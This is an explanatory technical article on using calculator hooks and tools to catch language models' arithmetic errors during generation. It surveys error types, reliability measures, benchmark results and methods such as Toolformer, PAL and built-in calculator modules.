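# Checking a language model's arithmetic with a calculator while it writes

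## What does a calculator check in a model's reasoning, and what would count as harm?

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Given a question about quantities, it usually writes out a worked solution, and some of the sums in it are wrong. A calculator hook is an ordinary program that reads the sums as they appear, recomputes them and steps in when one is wrong. In software engineering, hooking an application means intercepting what it does and changing it, and de Mijolla, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Language hooks*.

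Recomputing a sum takes almost no compute, but the hook interrupts the model partway through a text that may have been heading for the right answer. An evaluation therefore has to test whether checking makes answers more reliable without spoiling those that were already right.

### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. At each step, the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and picks one to add to the text. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. Nothing in this procedure marks a number as doubtful. If the model gets a multiplication wrong, it uses the wrong result in choosing every later token, just as it uses the numbers in the question.

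Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-rithmetic* how GPT-5's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, so that 18142 becomes 181 and 42. Long addition runs from the units column leftwards, because any column may carry a one into the next. A model writing from the left therefore has to produce a leading digit before it has written the digits that decide whether a carry arrives. One of the two main faults that Bie and colleagues found in long additions arises here. The model omits the carry when a column adds up to 10, or carries a one when the column adds up to only 9.

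A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. It helps because later steps can use the intermediate results the model has written down. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), one of the smaller GPT-3 models solved 20.6% of the school math problems when it wrote out the steps, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone.

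The same text also carries mistakes forward. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) starts from the observation that a single wrong step tends to propagate, with the model generating more tokens from a false premise. Current models sometimes write that a line looks wrong and redo it, unlike the models Cobbe and colleagues described in 2021, which they said had no mechanism for correcting their own errors and produced solutions that soon became unrecoverable after going off course.

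### Slips and set-up errors

A printer packs 47 crates with 386 leaflets each, throws away 1,500 spoiled leaflets and splits the rest equally between two depots. How many leaflets does each depot get? Here are a correct solution and two wrong ones.

| | Correct | Arithmetic slip | Set-up error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 47 × 386 = 18,142 | 47 × 386 = 18,042 | 47 × 386 = 18,142 |
| Line 2 | 18,142 − 1,500 = 16,642 | 18,042 − 1,500 = 16,542 | 18,142 ÷ 2 = 9,071 |
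| Line 3 | 16,642 ÷ 2 = 8,321 | 16,542 ÷ 2 = 8,271 | 9,071 − 1,500 = 7,571 |

A lost carry is enough to produce the wrong product in the middle column. Multiplying 47 by 300 and by 80 gives a total of 17,860, and 47 × 6 adds 282. In the tens column, 6 and 8 make 14, and without the carried 1, the hundreds digit comes out as 0 instead of 1. Lines 2 and 3 are calculated correctly from the wrong product, so the answer is 50 leaflets short. A program that recomputes each line will flag only line 1, so the useful time to step in is before the model writes line 2.

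An arithmetic slip is a written calculation with a stated result that doesn't equal its expression. Finding one takes no knowledge of the problem's details, such as the leaflets and depots here. A set-up error is a correctly computed calculation that is the wrong one for the problem. In the right-hand column, the model subtracts the whole 1,500 from one depot's half. All three lines are true, so a calculator passes them. The same goes for miscopied numbers. A calculator passes 47 × 368 = 17,296 because the multiplication is correct, even though the numbers are the wrong ones.

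Published error counts do not always separate the mistakes a calculator can catch from those it can't. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), for instance, has a category called "wrong calculation", which covers any mistake in carrying out the right method, including miscounts and picking the wrong option after a correct derivation. A calculator would miss a good part of these. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) examined wrong first attempts at school problems by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, and found that 67.1% contained no false equation. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied the 16 eggs by the three she eats, then reached $82 without making an arithmetic error. The right answer is $18. Stronger models may well make a different mix of errors, so the percentage can't be applied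 to them, but recomputing the arithmetic won't reveal any model's set-up errors.

### Where the calculator comes in

A model without a calculator has to plan, calculate every result and catch its own mistakes. A model-called calculator, which runs only when the model writes a request for it, supplies the results, but the model still has to choose the calculation and write the request at the right moment. With a calculator hook, the model plans and calculates as it would without a calculator, and the hook takes over only the decision to check.

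In the leaflet example, if the model calls the calculator, the wrong product, 18,042, never appears. With a hook, the model writes 18,042 first. The hook built by de Mijolla and colleagues then replaces it with the right product, while the one built by Elimelech and colleagues adds a message that the line is wrong and leaves the model to correct it. None of these methods corrects the set-up error.

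### Accuracy, reliability and harm

Experiments on hooks compare checked generation, where a model writes with a hook active, with plain generation, where the same model writes without one. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. Reliability is how consistently a model gets the same problem right across repeated attempts. A simple measure of reliability is the share of questions the model gets right every time, which *BrainBench* (2026) uses with ten runs per question.

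The two can come apart. Suppose a model tries four problems five times each, and a hook then produces one of two outcomes.

| Correct attempts out of five | Plain | Checked, outcome A | Checked, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Problem 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Problem 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Problems right every time | 2 | 2 | 1 |

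Accuracy rises by 15 points in both outcomes. The number of problems a user can rely on the model to solve stays the same in A but falls in B, because the model now gets problem 2 wrong one time in five.

Something close to outcome A has happened in practice. Elimelech and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-4B on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each. With their checker, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 24.8%, or roughly 190 more correct answers, but the number of problems the model got right in all five runs rose only from 254 to 255. A larger model in the same experiment, Qwen3-30B, improved on both measures, so using a checker does not always produce this gap.

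This is not limited to hooks. On the auditing tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both pass 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 passes all eight attempts on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on practically none. The test also gets stricter as the number of attempts rises, so a reliability figure from five runs should not be compared directly with one from twenty. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models office tasks twenty times each, and Claude Opus 5's pass rate fell from 66.5% on a single attempt to 47.5% on all twenty.

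*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency in another way. It takes the success rate p on each task and averages (2p − 1)² over tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. By that measure, outcome A scores lower than plain generation, 0.68 against 0.76, because the model now solves problem 4 occasionally instead of never. Few people who want correct sums would call that a loss, so the number of problems the model gets right every time seems a better measure for judging a hook.

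A calculator check does harm when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this harm if the check also fixes at least as many wrong answers. In *After the Fix* (2026), a study of AI agents that reuse corrected records of earlier work, the correction turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, so the score stayed at 45%.

A little algebra, following the definitions in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), shows when to worry. Let a be the share of problems the model gets right unaided, h the share of those right answers that an intervention breaks, and r the share of the wrong answers that it repairs. Then

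change in accuracy = r(1 − a) − ha.

When a is high, the model has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to break. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) discusses a test in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school problems right, then 183 after one round of reviewing its own answers without outside help. Only nine answers were wrong before the review. If the review had repaired four of them (44%), breaking four of the 191 correct answers (about 2%) would have cancelled the benefit. The two totals show a net loss of eight correct answers, so the review could have broken anywhere from 8 to 17, depending on how many it repaired.

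Published results should therefore report both how many wrong answers a method repairs and how many right ones it breaks. *BiVerify* (2026), which tests a way of checking mathematical solutions, reports that its method repaired 261 wrong answers and broke 22 right ones over 1,190 attempts. That is a large net gain for models that started out 46% correct. The method repaired 40% of the wrong answers and broke 4% of the right ones. At those rates, a model that was already 95% correct would lose nearly two points of accuracy. There is no particular reason to expect the rates to hold, but success on hard problems does not guarantee success on easy ones.

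Harm is hard to count because results vary by chance. If a model solves a problem on 60% of attempts, a plain run will be right and a checked run wrong 24% of the time, even if the hook does nothing. It helps to repeat the runs and to look separately at the answers in which the hook never intervened. Elimelech and colleagues did both, and found that accuracy on answers their checker had not flagged did not change beyond statistical error.

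### GSM8K and GSM-Hard

Much of the evidence on calculators comes from two sets of word problems. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. It has about 8,500 human-written problems, 1,319 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. The numbers in the problems are small, and *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) cites a count in which half of them are whole numbers from 0 to 8. A calculator therefore has few arithmetic errors to catch, which makes GSM8K a good place to look for harm.

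Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard to test how models handle large numbers. They took the GSM8K test problems and replaced one number in each with a random integer of up to seven digits. Working out the 1,319 new answers by hand would have taken too much work, so they had a model write a small program for each original problem, kept the programs that gave the known answer, put in the large number and ran them again. The model still failed on about 50 problems after 100 rounds, and Gao and colleagues answered those themselves. The method assumes that a program with the right answer also has the right reasoning. They inspected 25 programs and found no exceptions, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

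Changing only one number makes many problems nonsensical. One GSM8K question describes a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which 12 are red, and asks how many are yellow. GSM-Hard changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738 but keeps the total at 75. The model that Gao and colleagues tested followed the same plan as before and answered −55,828,829 yellow cars. The plan should give −46,593,607, so the answer was miscalculated as well as impossible. In 16 of the 25 pairs they compared, the model's reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, and they concluded that arithmetic errors were the main reason for the lower scores.

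De Mijolla and colleagues also found that the version of GPT-3.5 they used often refused to answer nonsensical questions, which a calculator can't fix. They made a filtered set from their sample of 500 GSM-Hard problems by dropping the 174 whose answer was negative or not a whole number. Scores on the full and filtered sets are not comparable, and the filter removes only questions whose absurdity shows in the final answer. In one of their examples from GSM-Hard, a student smashes windows in a school car park that holds 3,977,391 students' cars. The answer, 3,977,439 windows, is positive and whole, so the filter would keep the question.

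## How often do current models get their own arithmetic wrong?

A calculator hook can raise a model's accuracy only where an arithmetic error makes the answer wrong. Models often make arithmetic errors when adding very long numbers. Recent models also make them when solving engineering problems, where from under 1% to 23% of correct answers contain one. But the best of these models now get so few answers wrong that fixing every arithmetic error would raise their scores by only about a point.

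### Adding long numbers

Bie and colleagues tested addition alone by asking models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They set 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They tested six models unaided: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. A reply passed if the right sum appeared anywhere in it, even next to a wrong one.

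All six unaided models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most were already making some mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because the digits then divide evenly into its three-digit tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually added the numbers in a short Python program. It still made errors when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

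The two main faults are the carrying mistake described earlier and misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but with the first number moved one place to the left it becomes 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues called an answer misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. The two faults account for more than half of every model's mistakes: 55.6% for Gemma 3 27B, 60.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62.9% for GPT-5, 77.5% for GPT-4o, 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

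A calculator would catch all of these errors. But few real problems involve 20-digit numbers, and newer versions have replaced all of these models.

### How slips add up

Bie and colleagues also tried to explain how the carrying mistakes accumulate. Suppose a sum has n columns where the total is 9 or 10, and the model gets each of them wrong with the same probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance of getting them all right is then

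(1 − p)^n.

About one column in five is a borderline case like this. Bie and colleagues tested models on sums that were typically 75 digits long and had exactly 15 borderline columns. They chose p to match each model's error rate, then checked whether the first mistake fell where the formula predicts. The match was close for Gemma 3 27B and looser for some others. Several models were less likely to make a mistake on the last borderline column than the formula predicts.

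Applying the same formula to a chain of thought, with n as the number of steps, means extrapolating, since Bie and colleagues fitted it to columns within one sum. If a model gets 0.5% of steps wrong, the chance of a solution with no errors is 0.995^20, or about 90%, at 20 steps and 61% at 100 steps. This assumes that every solution is equally risky. If the model instead got 5% of steps wrong in one solution out of ten and none in the rest, the average error rate would still be 0.5%, but about 94% of 20-step solutions would have no errors.

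In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) reject the assumption that errors are independent. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, including addition, multiplication, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts in choosing the next one. If attention is slightly off, it is off in the same way throughout the task, so the small errors are related and build up as the task gets longer. The model writes a wrong token only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

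Their formula has two fitted numbers. One, r, is the noise per token, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly compete with the right one. The general version uses the incomplete gamma function, but for q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with the independent formula, choosing r so that the two agree at length 20.

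| Length of task | Independent errors, p = 0.5% | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 40 | 81.8% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 9.0% |

When errors accumulate, short tasks almost never fail and long ones nearly always do. Raju and Netrapalli found that assuming independent errors fit their data poorly, while their own formula fit well in almost every case. The exception was plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the formula did not fit at all. They suspect that the model switches methods depending on the length of the numbers. When they made it follow one digit-by-digit method, its accuracy fit the formula.

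The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Bie and colleagues studied where the first bad carry falls in sums of similar difficulty, while Raju and Netrapalli studied how accuracy changes with length. Neither group tested word problems. Still, the two accounts have different implications for a hook. If errors are independent, even short calculations will sometimes be wrong, and each extra line adds the same risk. If errors accumulate, the small multiplications in a school problem should hardly ever fail, and a hook would mostly help with long mechanical work.

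### Slips in engineering solutions

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026), a test of engineering problems, is the best source of evidence closer to ordinary use. A program fills each of its 150 problem templates with new numbers and computes the answer and every intermediate value. Eleven models, including recent releases such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 15 versions of each problem without tools. A checking program then read the finished solutions, recomputed every calculation it could parse, and flagged any result that was not a correct rounding. A hook does much the same, but early enough to help the model.

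| Model | Score on final answers | Correct answers with a flagged slip | Calculations read per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
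| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

Among the five best models, the share of correct answers that contain a flagged arithmetic error ranges from 0.6% to 14.3%. A good score on final answers doesn't guarantee clean arithmetic, as Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash show. The shares differ partly because some models show more working than others. Qwen3-235B has the highest share of flagged answers, but it also shows about twice as many calculations as Claude Sonnet 5. Both models make errors in roughly 2.5% to 3% of their calculations, compared with about 0.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

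Engineering experts judged 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 as real slips. But in solutions from five other models, the check found only 43% of the faulty steps that experts had marked inside correct answers. Some of the steps it missed were reasoning errors that no calculator could detect. Gull and colleagues checked only the solution a model presents, not the reasoning that some providers return as separate text. A model may well make slips in that reasoning and fix them before it writes the solution.

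Wrong answers matter more for a hook because those are the ones it could repair. Gull and colleagues had three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. The experts checked each answer first for invented values or equations, then for errors of set-up, formula, unit and sign, and finally for calculation errors. They stopped at the first error they found, so an answer counted as a calculation error only if it had none of the earlier errors. Calculation errors caused most of the wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B. They were also the largest category for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the four, which made more conceptual errors than the others.

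That looks promising for calculators, but the category includes faulty algebra, which a program that only does arithmetic can't check. The experts also read answers that the models gave at their default settings, under which GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B don't reason before writing a solution. When Gull and colleagues turned reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 85.2% to 96.9% and Gemma 4 26B's from 87.2% to 94.2%. Reasoning probably removed many of the slips that a calculator would have caught.

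### Where calculation is a minor cause

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) found calculation errors to be far less important. They studied cases where a model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one, testing five models on six sets of questions about images, such as diagrams and geometric figures. They cut each chain of thought at every line break and made the model answer from what it had written so far. When an earlier answer was right but the final one was wrong, another model compared the two stages and classified the main cause as misreading the image, bad logic or bad calculation.

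Calculation was not the largest error category in any of the 30 combinations of model and question set. Its share ranged from zero to 20.6%, even though the category also included choosing the wrong formula.

Much of the contrast with engineering comes from the task. A model looking at a picture can misread it, and in one example a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then changed its answer to five as it kept reasoning. Engineering problems state their quantities in words, sometimes supply the formula, and involve awkward decimals, so errors are more likely to come from calculation than from misreading. The selection also differs. Caldarella and colleagues looked only at chains that had been right at some point, so their count would leave out a model that slipped early and never recovered. They also used a model to label the errors, while Gull and colleagues used human experts.

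Hegde found that two thirds of LLaMA-2's wrong answers contained no false equation. This also fits the pattern, since those were school problems with small numbers. How many errors a calculator can catch depends on the problems as well as the model.

Caldarella and colleagues also found that models lose right answers even without being interrupted. On a third of the problems in AIME 2025, a math competition, Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer after an earlier part of its reasoning had yielded the right one. Some of those early answers may have been lucky, since the model had to answer many times. Even so, when a checked run starts well and then goes wrong, the hook did not necessarily cause the error.

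### Does a slip spoil the answer?

The flagged slips in correct engineering answers show that a model can make an arithmetic mistake and still reach the right answer. Some mistakes are too small to matter. Gull and colleagues generally accepted a final answer within 0.2% of the true value, though 17 of their 150 templates specify the answer's digits and allow no tolerance. A model can also detect a mistake and work around it.

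In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and asked them to finish each solution. In one version the steps were correct, and in the other an equation had a deliberately false result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.

| Model | Correct steps | One false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
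| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The smallest models lost 56 to 58 points, GPT 5.2 lost seven, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. With 100 problems, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between small and large models is far too big to be explained that way. GPT-4o mini, given 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given 40 − 7 = 89, labeled the 89 a typo and continued with 33. Mistral Large redid the same calculation correctly without pointing out the error.

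Large models may be worse at recovering from their own errors than these results suggest. Many of the planted errors are obvious, whereas a missed carry produces a number that looks about right. The solutions were also short, and someone else had written the opening steps. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) is more realistic because it disrupts the model's own reasoning partway through. The open-weight reasoning models it tested generally recovered, and larger ones did so more often. Early disruptions did more damage than late ones.

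A calculator would not have flagged every planted error. In another version of the test, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the units partway through, for instance by writing 160 minutes as 9,600 seconds. The arithmetic was still correct, but GPT 5.2's score fell by eight points, about as much as it did with a false equation. Some of the questions didn't say which unit they wanted, so part of that drop may be due to how the answers were marked.

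Multiplying the share of solutions that contain a slip by the drop in score from a planted error gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses to slips. A planted error lowered GPT 5.2's score by seven points and Ministral 3B's by 58. If 10% of solutions contain a slip, as in the 20-step example, GPT 5.2 would lose about 0.7 points of accuracy and Ministral 3B nearly six. The gap is probably wider in practice, because a small model is likely to make more slips.

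### The most that checking could add

A hook can repair a wrong answer only if it can read the error and the model then reaches the right result. Coverage is the share of a model's errors that appear in a form the checker can read and test. The recovery rate is the share of flagged wrong answers that end up right after the hook steps in. If a is the model's accuracy without the hook, then

largest possible gain = (1 − a) × coverage × recovery rate.

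This leaves out any right answers the hook breaks, so the real gain can only be smaller.

For the five best models on the engineering test, the first factor is very small. Across 11,250 answers, they lost the equivalent of 231 full marks. Solutions with no readable answer accounted for 71 of these, and partly right answers for 34. The remaining 126 came from wrong answers, which made up 1.1% of all answers. Even if all of these came from slips and a hook repaired every one, the average score would rise by about one point, or slightly more if some of the partly right answers also improved.

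Perfect checking could help more with a model that doesn't reason first. GPT-5.4 mini lost nearly 15 points at its default setting, and calculation errors caused most of the wrong answers that the experts read, so perfect checking might recover seven points or more. Turning on reasoning raised its score by 12 points. On the image questions, perfect checking could gain little because most of the lost answers had other causes. R1-VL lost a right answer on 14.2% of the questions in one set, MathVista, but calculation errors caused only 19% of those losses, so preventing all of these errors would gain 2.7 points.

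There is more room to improve reliability. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning scored 96.9%, but it solved all 15 versions of only 72% of the engineering problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the eleven models, did so for 90%. The versions use different numbers, so this is not quite the same as repeating one question, but it does show how often a model fails on a type of problem it can usually solve. In 58 of the problems, every version requires the same steps. The five best models still solved some versions and failed others in 7% to 34% of these problems, even though they evidently knew the method. Occasional slips would produce this pattern, since a single slip is enough to prevent a model from solving all 15 versions.

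## How can a model hand a calculation to a calculator as it writes?

The first methods for letting a language model use a calculator date from 2021 to 2023, when models were far worse at arithmetic. The methods' scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer systems still use the same ideas.

### The GSM8K calculator

When Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, they also trained their models to use a calculator. The worked solutions in the training set contain annotations. After an expression and its equals sign, double angle brackets enclose the same expression with its result, and the result then appears again as ordinary text. A model trained on these solutions learns to write annotations of its own. During a test, a program looks out for them and takes over at the right moment. The first line of the leaflet problem would go like this:

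| Step | Source of the text | Text added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 47 × 386 = |
| 2 | Model | two opening angle brackets, then 47 × 386 = |
| 3 | Calculator | 18142 |
| 4 | Model | two closing angle brackets, then 18142 |

In step 3, the program passes the expression to eval, a Python function that evaluates expressions given as text. The result replaces the tokens the model would have picked after the equals sign. If the evaluation takes too long or produces an error, the program does nothing and the model picks the next tokens as usual. A badly formed expression therefore leads to the model's own guess, with no warning. The program also controls only the text inside the brackets, so the model has to copy the number correctly in step 4.

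Cobbe and colleagues added the annotations to solutions other people had written, using fixed rules and a language model trained for the job. They considered wrong annotations highly unlikely, but the process quite often skipped lines that could have been annotated. A model that learns from such solutions will probably leave some lines unannotated too, and the calculator does nothing on those.

The version of the calculator that Cobbe and colleagues used for all their published results also had minor bugs. They estimated that the bugs lowered scores by less than 1% in most experiments. Fixing them raised accuracy by about 1% when a second model picked the best of many solutions.

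All their models had the calculator, so a later paper gives a better idea of how much it helped. Wang, Li and Lu (2024), in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained Llama models on the same annotations. With the calculator, Llama-1-7B scored 40.0% on GSM8K and Llama-2-7B scored 45.1%. Another team had trained the same two models without a calculator and got 35.9% and 41.6%. The gain of about four points may partly reflect other differences in training. Wang and colleagues also found that a smaller model, run on one question at a time, wrote about 40 tokens a second with or without the calculator.

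### Learning when to call

The GSM8K calculator needs training solutions with the calculations already marked. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to work out for itself where calling a tool would help. They used ordinary web text and five tools, including a calculator for the four basic operations.

The model first reads a handful of examples and suggests places in the text for a calculator call. A program then runs each suggested call. The call stays in the training text only if its result makes the next few words easier to predict. Let p₁ to p₅ be the probabilities that the model gives to the five tokens that actually come next. The measure of difficulty, called the loss, is

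loss = −(5 log p₁ + 4 log p₂ + 3 log p₃ + 2 log p₄ + log p₅) / 15.

The earlier tokens count for more, which favors calls placed just before the number they help with. The rule for keeping a call is

loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold.

Schick and colleagues calculated the loss without the result twice, once with no call and once with the expression but no answer, and used the lower figure. A call therefore doesn't count as helpful if the expression alone lowers the loss as much as the result does. If the result raises the probability of the next token from 5% to 60% and changes nothing else, the loss falls by 5/15 × log 12, or about 0.83 with natural logarithms.

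One text in Schick and colleagues' data compares a temperature of 735 K on Venus with an expected 499 K, then gives the ratio. The call 735 ÷ 499 = 1.47 lowered the loss by 1.59. Another text reports that 85 patients, or 23%, were hospitalized. The model generated a call to divide 85 by 23, a meaningless calculation that raised the loss by 0.02. Filtering calls by their effect on the loss can reject such calculations without anyone having to read them. But useful calculator calls are rare in web text, so Schick and colleagues had to process more than a million documents to find a few thousand.

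The trained model, Toolformer, writes an expression followed by an arrow. Generation then pauses while a program inserts the result. To encourage calls, Schick and colleagues let the model start one whenever the marker that opens a call was among its ten most likely next tokens, but only once per question. On three sets of school problems, Toolformer used the calculator for 97.9% of questions.

| Accuracy | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
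|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, the original model | 7.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Toolformer with calls switched off | 14.8% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Toolformer | 40.4% | 29.4% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3, about 25 times larger | 14.0% | 10.0% | 19.8% |

Toolformer could not use the result of one calculator call in a later call, because its training text had no examples of this. For the leaflet problem, it would have had to write the whole calculation as one expression, (47 × 386 − 1,500) ÷ 2.

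Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS*, removed this limit by going back to worked solutions. They converted seven existing sets of math problems into one collection, Calc-X, with more than 300,000 examples. In each solution, a "gadget" tag encloses the expression, an "output" tag encloses what the calculator returns and a "result" tag encloses the final answer. When a model trained on the collection writes the closing gadget tag, a program evaluates the expression and adds the output to the text. The model then continues writing and can use the output in its next call to the calculator.

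Kadlčík and colleagues trained small models on Calc-X and, for comparison, on the original solutions without the tags. The calculator roughly doubled accuracy on average. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters went from 19.2% to 39.6% on GSM8K, but it scored 33.5% with or without the calculator on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice problems. The AQuA-RAT solutions are free text, and an automatic search for equations had found only 1.6 calculations per solution to tag. The researchers concluded that the models used the calculator inconsistently because they had so few calls to learn from. The lines that Cobbe and colleagues' process skipped could have had a similar effect.

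### Writing a program instead

In PAL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model does no arithmetic at all. It writes a program, and Python runs it to get the answer. For the leaflet problem, the program might be:

```
crates = 47
leaflets_per_crate = 386
spoiled = 1500
depots = 2
answer = (crates * leaflets_per_crate - spoiled) / depots
```

The model learns the format from a few examples in the prompt, which leave out the final answers so that it has no results to imitate. Gao and colleagues found that variable names matter. Descriptive names link each number to what it stands for in the question.

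Python ran the program only once, after the model had finished writing it. The result was not returned to the model, so the model could not check it for absurdities, such as a negative number of bumper cars. Gao and colleagues pointed out that Python could also run the program piece by piece and return each value to the model, but they did not try this.

"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" reports that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, scored 72.0% on GSM8K with PAL and 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the paper's table gives 61.2% for PAL and 23.1% for chain of thought, while its text gives 61.5% and 20.1%. PAL's advantage is far larger on GSM-Hard, as expected if large numbers mainly cause arithmetic errors. The comparison may favor PAL slightly, since most of the reference answers in GSM-Hard came from programs of the same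 kind.

Codex still got 28% of the GSM8K problems wrong when Python did all the arithmetic, because its programs either failed to run or calculated the wrong thing.

### A calculator inside the model

Toolformer and the Calcformers have to write extra text for every call. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) avoids this by building the calculator into the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the numbers that represent the token. Dietz and Klakow put their module, the Integrated Gated Calculator, after the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B and left the model's own weights unchanged.

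The module runs once, where the user's question ends and the model's answer begins. Its first part searches the layer's output for the two numbers and the operation. The second, a fixed calculator, computes the result. The third feeds the digits of the result into the tokens that follow, through gates that control how much each token changes. If a question involves no arithmetic, the gates can stay almost closed, and the model writes as it would have without the module.

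Ordinary training can't teach the first part what to look for. It traces an error in the output back through the model and adjusts each part a little, but the calculator works with whole digits, which blocks the trace. Dietz and Klakow therefore labeled each training question with the right numbers and operation, and trained the first part directly on those labels.

The module scored 99% both overall and on multiplication in BIG-bench Arithmetic, a set of plain arithmetic problems with numbers of up to five digits. Llama with a trained add-on of the same size but no calculator scored 70% overall and only 22% on multiplication. The calculator makes no mistakes on numbers of this size, so the remaining 1% of errors must come from misreading the question or miswriting the result.

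The module can't yet help much with a chain of thought. It handles one calculation per question and runs before the model starts writing, so it doesn't help with one that comes up halfway through a solution. It also can't handle numbers beyond a fixed length. Dietz and Klakow did not test it on word problems, where the model has to work out which calculation to do.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to act as the calculator. The model works on a grid like squared paper. At each step, it reads only three cells and outputs a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. An ordinary program writes these down and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, and the model handles all of them correctly. A computer-checked proof shows that it therefore gets every step right for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding program works properly.

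Mohsenvand's system made no mistakes on 220 test problems, which included additions of up to 1,000 digits and multiplications of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, and its three errors were all in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. It did far better than the models that Bie and colleagues tested, but it could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, whereas Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer.

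### Learning by trial and error

A model can also learn to use a calculator through reinforcement learning. It attempts many problems, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. This works only if the model sometimes uses the calculator during those attempts. A model with no experience of calculators may never use one, even for hard arithmetic, which leaves no successful uses for training to reinforce.

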